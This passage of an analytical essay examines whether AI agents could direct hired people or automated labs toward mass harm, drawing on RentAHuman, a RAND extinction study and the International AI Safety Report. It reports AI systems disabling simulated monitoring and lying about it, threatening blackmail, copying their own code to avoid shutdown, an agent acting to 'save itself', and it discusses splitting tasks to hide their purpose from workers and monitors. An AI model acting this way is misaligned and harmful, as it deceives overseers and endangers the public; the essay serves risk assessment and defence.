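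Krook sometimes claims more than his evidence supports. He writes in his introduction that relatively simple agents can now commit physical crimes through hired people, but later writes that agents could soon have the abilities they need. The later claim fits the evidence better. He treats RentAHuman as a prototype, and one of his examples is a request to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at a club in Barcelona. The listing shows an agent specifying a time, a place and an object, but having a drink delivered is very different from obtaining a weapon.

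A platform might notice a connection between jobs that its workers miss. Help Net Security observes that photographing a building, collecting a package and registering a company all look lawful, and that one AI system could coordinate them and pay for them from a single wallet. That wallet would help defenders by linking the jobs, as payments helped investigators uncover Islamic State's purchasing network.

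Checking one listing at a time would be less useful. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on their 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, and the researchers had already judged 51 of those abusive. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after classifying this set. More importantly, the rules caught requests that looked improper on their own, whereas a well-chosen fragment of a dangerous project would look like any other errand.

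### Supervising strangers

WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on RentAHuman for two days and earned nothing. Nobody contacted him, although he asked for only $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, an AI agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up.

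Rogers realised the job was a promotion for a company he had never heard of, and stopped replying. The agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours, sometimes only half an hour apart, asking whether he had delivered the flowers. It then emailed his work address. Futurism's *Boss Moves* reports that his last job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, also came to nothing and turned out to be another advertisement for AI.

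This is a rare direct observation of an AI agent supervising a physical task, though it is one man's experience in the platform's first weeks, and a journalist looking for a story is more curious than most couriers. The agent could keep sending reminders, but they only made him less willing. He also worked out what a harmless errand was really for, and he abandoned it because he disliked that purpose.

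Clients on the platform mostly check work through evidence the worker sends. In the May listings, 37 per cent asked for photographs and 27 per cent for video. A photograph is good proof that someone held up a sign in Budapest, but much weaker proof that a metal part has the right dimensions, and it may show nothing about a material's purity.

Khan's network handled this problem by keeping its own engineer in the Malaysian factory. An AI orchestrator could also hire an inspector, but anyone competent to check a part would also have a good chance of recognising the project.

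Workers may also send false evidence. King argues that science suits AI partly because experiments can confuse a scientist but don't deliberately mislead one. But a contractor whose pay depends on a photograph has a reason to make a bad job look good.

### Correcting failures

Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo sell AI assistants and employ people to deal with the software's mistakes, according to Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, which summarises a CNBC report. The software handles online research and simple digital tasks but struggles with telephone calls and practical judgement, so the companies pass some jobs to human workers.

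Dazzle's chief executive gave the example of a customer who wanted several things done at home, including repairing a broken window and buying a glass table top. The AI system confused the two kinds of glass and began to consider whether the table top would fit the window. A human worker quickly saw the mistake and took over.

The worker could do that because he knew what the customer wanted. A contractor told only to buy a sheet of glass of a certain size would have bought it. Splitting a project into steps that hide its purpose therefore removes the check these companies rely on. The companies have a commercial reason to say that software still needs human help, and the software may need less of it each year. But a human organiser who kept his workers ignorant would also lose their corrections, so weak software is not the only cause of the difficulty.

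An invented example shows how much depends on finding mistakes. Suppose a project has 30 essential jobs, and each contractor gets the job right 90 per cent of the time.

| What the orchestrator can do | Chance that all 30 jobs end up right |
|---|---|
| Never notices a failure | 4% |
| Notices half of the failures and has those jobs redone once | 18% |
| Notices every failure and has those jobs redone once | 74% |

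The contractors are equally good in all three rows. An orchestrator who can't inspect the work would gain little from more contractors or a better plan.

### A laboratory trial with novices

An orchestrator could use beginners taught by an AI system instead of specialists who might recognise the work. Aum's biological programme failed partly for lack of hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether an AI adviser can make up for this.

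In one trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only ordinary internet resources. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the other group. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five, so the trial provides no evidence that AI help enabled more novices to finish.

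The results for single tasks were a little more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate includes the possibility of no effect. A real improvement of that size would compound over a longer project. If three independent tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. The completion rates showed no such increase, although each group had only a handful of successes, too few to measure a smaller change.

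The trial is strong evidence about beginners advised by mid-2025 models. It is weaker evidence about experienced people, who might need advice on only one unfamiliar step. It also did not test fragmentation, since each novice worked through the tasks and could learn from earlier mistakes.

AI models have improved a great deal since then, and a newer one might explain a procedure more clearly or recognise from a photograph that something has gone wrong. No later trial of this kind seems to exist, so the effect of the 2026 models on novices in a laboratory is unmeasured. Better scores on written tests would not establish that effect, because the trial measured what people managed to do in the laboratory.

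### Shops and automated laboratories

Running a small business is an easier test of an AI orchestrator because nobody has to hide anything. Hannah Fry, a British mathematician and broadcaster, let an autonomous agent called Cass try it, and Cass attempted to sell mugs to save itself. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) compares the experiment to a case file on bad incentives, borrowed identities and a new kind of insider risk.

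One agent's failures can show what goes wrong, but not how often. Measuring a useful failure rate would require many attempts at the same job and a record of every time a person stepped in. No known trial has measured this rate for an AI system that directs hired strangers through a long physical project.

King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. He and his colleagues later built Adam, a robotic machine that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. Its successor, Eve, searched for possible drugs. Eve's design led to self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse experiments by themselves within a defined field.

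King has spent much of his career on such machines and expects a great deal from them, but he writes that human scientists are still better at physical work and at the practical understanding that comes with it. He thinks AI can already automate the separate parts of science and that the main problem now is integrating them. Khan's customers had a similar problem putting together the centrifuge parts they received.

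Laboratory robots matter to fragmentation mainly because they can't become suspicious. A technician given a telltale step might refuse it or call the police. If a robot does the step, that technician isn't there to notice, so the laboratory has to examine the order before work begins. The risk is limited for now because people design each self-driving laboratory for particular experiments, supply its materials and maintain it. These machines can also record everything they do, and King wants their developers to build in such complete records. A human contractor who took back his drawings, as Khan's consultant did in Malaysia, would leave investigators much less evidence.

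### Why digital success is not enough

AI systems have already carried out parts of large projects inside computer networks. Help Net Security reports that in 2025, attackers split a cyber espionage campaign against about thirty organisations into harmless-looking tasks for an AI system. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents coordinated in an unauthorised intrusion into a company's computer systems, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

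These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can handle so many pieces at once, but weaker evidence for Krook's scenario. In the espionage campaign, the roles were reversed: people held the whole plan and the AI system carried out the pieces. In the intrusion, the agents worked with other agents rather than with people, who would have needed pay, transport and reassurance.

Failure is also a much smaller setback in software than in physical work. An agent can retry a failed step at once, and thousands of attempts may cost very little, while a contractor who ruins a part needs more material and time. Network records can expose an intruder, but an intruder does not have to obtain anything like fissile material or ask a chemist to make something with no peaceful use.

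An AI system's digital skills would help a physical project most with office work. Buhary Tahir spent years building the contacts through which he placed Khan's orders, and an AI system could probably write to more suppliers in a day than he could in a month. It would still need someone to do the job the engineer did on the factory floor in Malaysia, and someone like Meyer to recognize that the drawings were no good.

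## Expert scenario studies: what an AI would need for each route

Trials with AI systems cover only short tasks, so researchers who want to judge a complete route to mass killing have to imagine it and check each stage against what they know. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, does this for nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately changing the Earth's climate to do harm).

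### How the RAND team worked

In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recounts. Forecasters have often put the chance of this happening by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that his team doubted such figures were much use to policymakers. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

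One convincing scenario would refute the team's hypothesis that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat, but rejecting many scenarios can't prove it, because one the team hasn't considered might work. The team reports finding no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. That finding rests partly on physical limits, such as the number of warheads, and partly on which scenarios three people thought of. Specialists have overlooked possibilities before, as they did with Iraq's enrichment method.

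The team also could not check its reasoning against real outcomes, because human extinction has never happened. A persuasive scenario may be wrong without anyone finding out. But working through a scenario can show that a popular story leaves out a necessary stage, and the team found several such gaps.

### Three routes to extinction

The table draws on Vermeer's article and on the passages of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

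| Route | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few warheads for so many scattered people |
| Pathogens | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out | Reaching isolated communities, and carrying on without human workers |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Making a vast amount of gas unnoticed |

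The team calculated that even nuclear attacks on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control without permission.

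In all three cases, governments have already made the fissile material and assembled the warheads, so the AI system would not need to hire workshops. The study is therefore little help in judging whether someone could divide up the work of building a bomb, as Khan's network tried to do for enrichment.

The pathogen route involves physical work, for which the AI system would need either human helpers or robots capable of many different tasks. As the disease spread, the AI system would also lose the people who keep power stations and data centres running, and the team thought the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down.

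The study acknowledges that a small population left after a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction might follow even if enough people survived the first one. It also notes that an adversary might combine several methods. The team still concluded that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless somebody was trying to cause it, and that even then it would be immensely hard.

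### Geoengineering and the problem of size

Vermeer's team did not think speeding up ordinary climate change could kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make other gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

He points out that this is less than the weight of plastic that humans produce every year. The world's chemical industry might be able to manage that amount, but it is enormous for a secret project. Three hundred megatons is 100,000 times the weight of all the chemical-weapon ingredients that inspectors accounted for in Iraq, and would fill 15 million lorries carrying 20 tonnes each.

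The warning sign here is in the combined output of many plants. A worker at one plant might see only ordinary chemical production, but a government that tracks industrial output, or an inspectorate that compares that output with what customers use, would have a much better chance of noticing.

According to the passages in The Sociable, the team thought an AI system would need to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing and conceal its intent, its actions and their effects. Vermeer likewise says the threat depends on evading international monitoring. The effects may be the hardest to hide, since scientists can measure a gas that stays in the air for centuries. But in the study's scenario the AI system builds up a stockpile before releasing it, so measurements of the air could come too late, and defenders would have to notice the factories and the stockpile.

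The team said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in any of this. A government with a large chemical industry already has the plants and the workforce, while an AI system would have to persuade or deceive the people who run the plants. Vermeer recommends restricting these gases whether or not AI is the danger. Restrictions might also make unexplained production easier to notice, because fewer innocent producers would be making the gases.

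### The four requirements as warning signs

The RAND team concluded that an AI system would fail to cause human extinction if it lacked any one of the study's four requirements, so each can serve as a warning sign. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence relevant to all four, although it does not test RAND's list. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers research published before December 2025.

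| Requirement | Related evidence by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Objective to cause extinction | Models sometimes acted against their developers' intentions; one chatbot threatened to blackmail a user |
| Control of physical systems | AI agents could operate some laboratory equipment |
| Persuading people and avoiding detection | In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it |
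| Carrying on without humans | In at least one laboratory test, a model copied what it took to be its own code to new servers |

The last row shows that the gap is much wider for some requirements than for others. Copying files to a server falls far short of keeping it supplied with electricity and spare parts after the engineers have died. The models in these tests usually failed in basic ways or were easy to catch, and no system combined the abilities over a long period in the real world.

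Vermeer thinks somebody could create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, because developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous. But waiting for all four would be a poor way to prevent mass harm. The two to watch for that purpose are control of physical systems and the ability to win people's help, because both involve the AI system's relations with the people or machines that do its physical work.

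Moon has since co-written *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which derives a different set of three indicators from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Because these indicators come from theory and RAND's four requirements come from scenarios, neither set has a record of successful warnings.

### Is extinction the wrong test?

Critics have objected mainly to the team's choice of test. Existential Risk Observatory argues that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, about 0.01 per cent, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The group therefore thinks that a test which requires killing everyone is far too strict for an AI system that could take control first.

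The ratio leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the Netherlands. Without troops to follow it, the bombing might have produced anger instead of surrender. An AI system would need an equivalent army, or people willing to act as one, and the RAND team was trying to examine the physical problem of obtaining them. Still, the criticism shows that counting survivors is a poor measure of whether humanity has lost control of its future.

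The group also objects that the team never explained why an advanced AI system should restrict itself to three methods. It compares the exercise to people predicting the thoughts of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. This is a reasonable warning about the limits of imagination, but those limits apply to pessimists too. A reader who commented on the criticism asked for a concrete counterexample, arguing that even a very intelligent system would have limited tools. He added that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and was not trying to reassure anyone about the horrors of nuclear war.

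Existential Risk Observatory says the team thought a pathogen attack would require widespread, generally capable robots, and overlooked hiring people. The passage in The Sociable mentions "the assistance of humans" as the alternative to robots, so the team did not overlook helpers entirely. The disagreement is about how easily an AI system could get human help. Hiring people for ordinary errands is easy, but the experience of Aum Shinrikyo and Khan's network suggests that it is much harder to hire them for work that a specialist would recognise.

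The group found the full study more worrying than Vermeer's article. By the group's reading, the study presents two of the three ways AI could cause nuclear war as serious risks, and classes them as less than existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The group asked RAND to redo the analysis.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon do not seem to have published a direct reply. But RAND researchers had studied catastrophes short of extinction before, and have done so since. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), whose team included Lathrop and Moon, covered events serious enough to set back civilisation around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), Vermeer considered a threat to "human well-being or government continuity", a much lower threshold than extinction,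 and examined options that included shutting down the internet worldwide. The paper covers some of what his critics had accused him of leaving out, though he did not present it as a reply to them.

### Expert assessments of chemical and biological risk

Assessments of chemical and biological weapons are usually narrower in scope than RAND's. They examine how much AI could help a person who already wants to make such a weapon. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded in January 2025 that AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. It also found the effect on real weapons unclear, partly because governments keep the evidence secret and the law often forbids the tests needed to determine that effect.

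A year later, Bengio and colleagues had stronger evidence about what AI systems know. In one study, a model did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting written virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released at least one model with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that it might help a novice make a weapon. The companies described the safeguards as a precaution, so their decisions do not prove that the models were dangerous.

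The evidence about practical help was mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a recent study in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but some had few participants, and the models they tested are now out of date. The later laboratory trial with novices found no sign that AI helped more of them finish. These results may all be correct, because answering questions, planning and doing laboratory work are different skills.

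Part of the dispute is about tacit knowledge. Bengio and colleagues write that AI can provide some kinds of it, for example by helping a user find out why an experiment went wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who thinks that much of this skill can't be put into words, would probably expect less from such advice.

Assessors have studied chemical weapons much less than biological ones. They also tend to test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might use several, so Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the danger. Experts disagree about who gains most, since AI might turn novices into capable attackers or mainly save time for people who already have the training. Trained people would need less help from outside specialists, so fewer people would have a chance to recognise the project.

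The studies discuss safeguards such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and better surveillance for unusual diseases, though surveillance can only help after people have been infected.

### Where the experts disagree

Physical limits explain less of the disagreement about extinction than one might expect. Existential Risk Observatory hardly disputes RAND's nuclear calculations, and even RAND's sceptical researchers accept that enough greenhouse gas could make the Earth uninhabitable. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, however, argues that extinction is extremely unlikely because a rogue AI would have to overcome so many physical limits. Physical steps are also central to the argument about biological weapons. Some experts think most novices would still fail to get equipment and regulated materials or to carry out complicated procedures.

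The wider disagreement is about what AI systems will become. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the current course of AI development is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction, and calls for the means to halt dangerous work. Anyone who expects AI to become far more capable than people will see today's obstacles as temporary. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute over loss of control, in which no one can stop AI systems from operating, to differing views about their future abilities, behaviour and use. They concluded that the systems of late 2025 could not cause loss of control.

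That conclusion may become outdated. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeated it in September and listed what AI would still have to get better at, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and gaining access to real-world systems. But the article also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The July 2026 intrusion, in which hundreds of agents worked together, took place after Bengio and colleagues had finished collecting evidence. It showed more coordination than they had described, though it involved no physical work.

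Expert studies are least informative about human vigilance. Some sceptics think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while the RAND team treats avoiding detection as something an AI system would have to achieve. Neither gives a figure for how often a supplier or an official would notice. History provides better evidence, and the Japanese police's delay over Aum's sarin plant shows that noticing a danger does not guarantee a prompt response.

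The warning signs may also be less definite than a factory or a suspicious order. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, who has worked with Moon to model the gradual loss of human control, says there might be no clear moment when people lose control. The loss could feel like convenience as AI systems came to shape all the options people choose from. If he is right, a society could become worse at questioning an AI system's requests without anyone trying to deceive people.

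RAND has also studied how officials might respond once they knew an attack was under way. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran the same exercise four times with people playing the most senior members of the US National Security Council. The players had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Unlike a written scenario, such an exercise can reveal disagreements that its designers did not foresee. But this one started after the attack had become obvious, so it cannot show whether anyone would have recognised the preparations.
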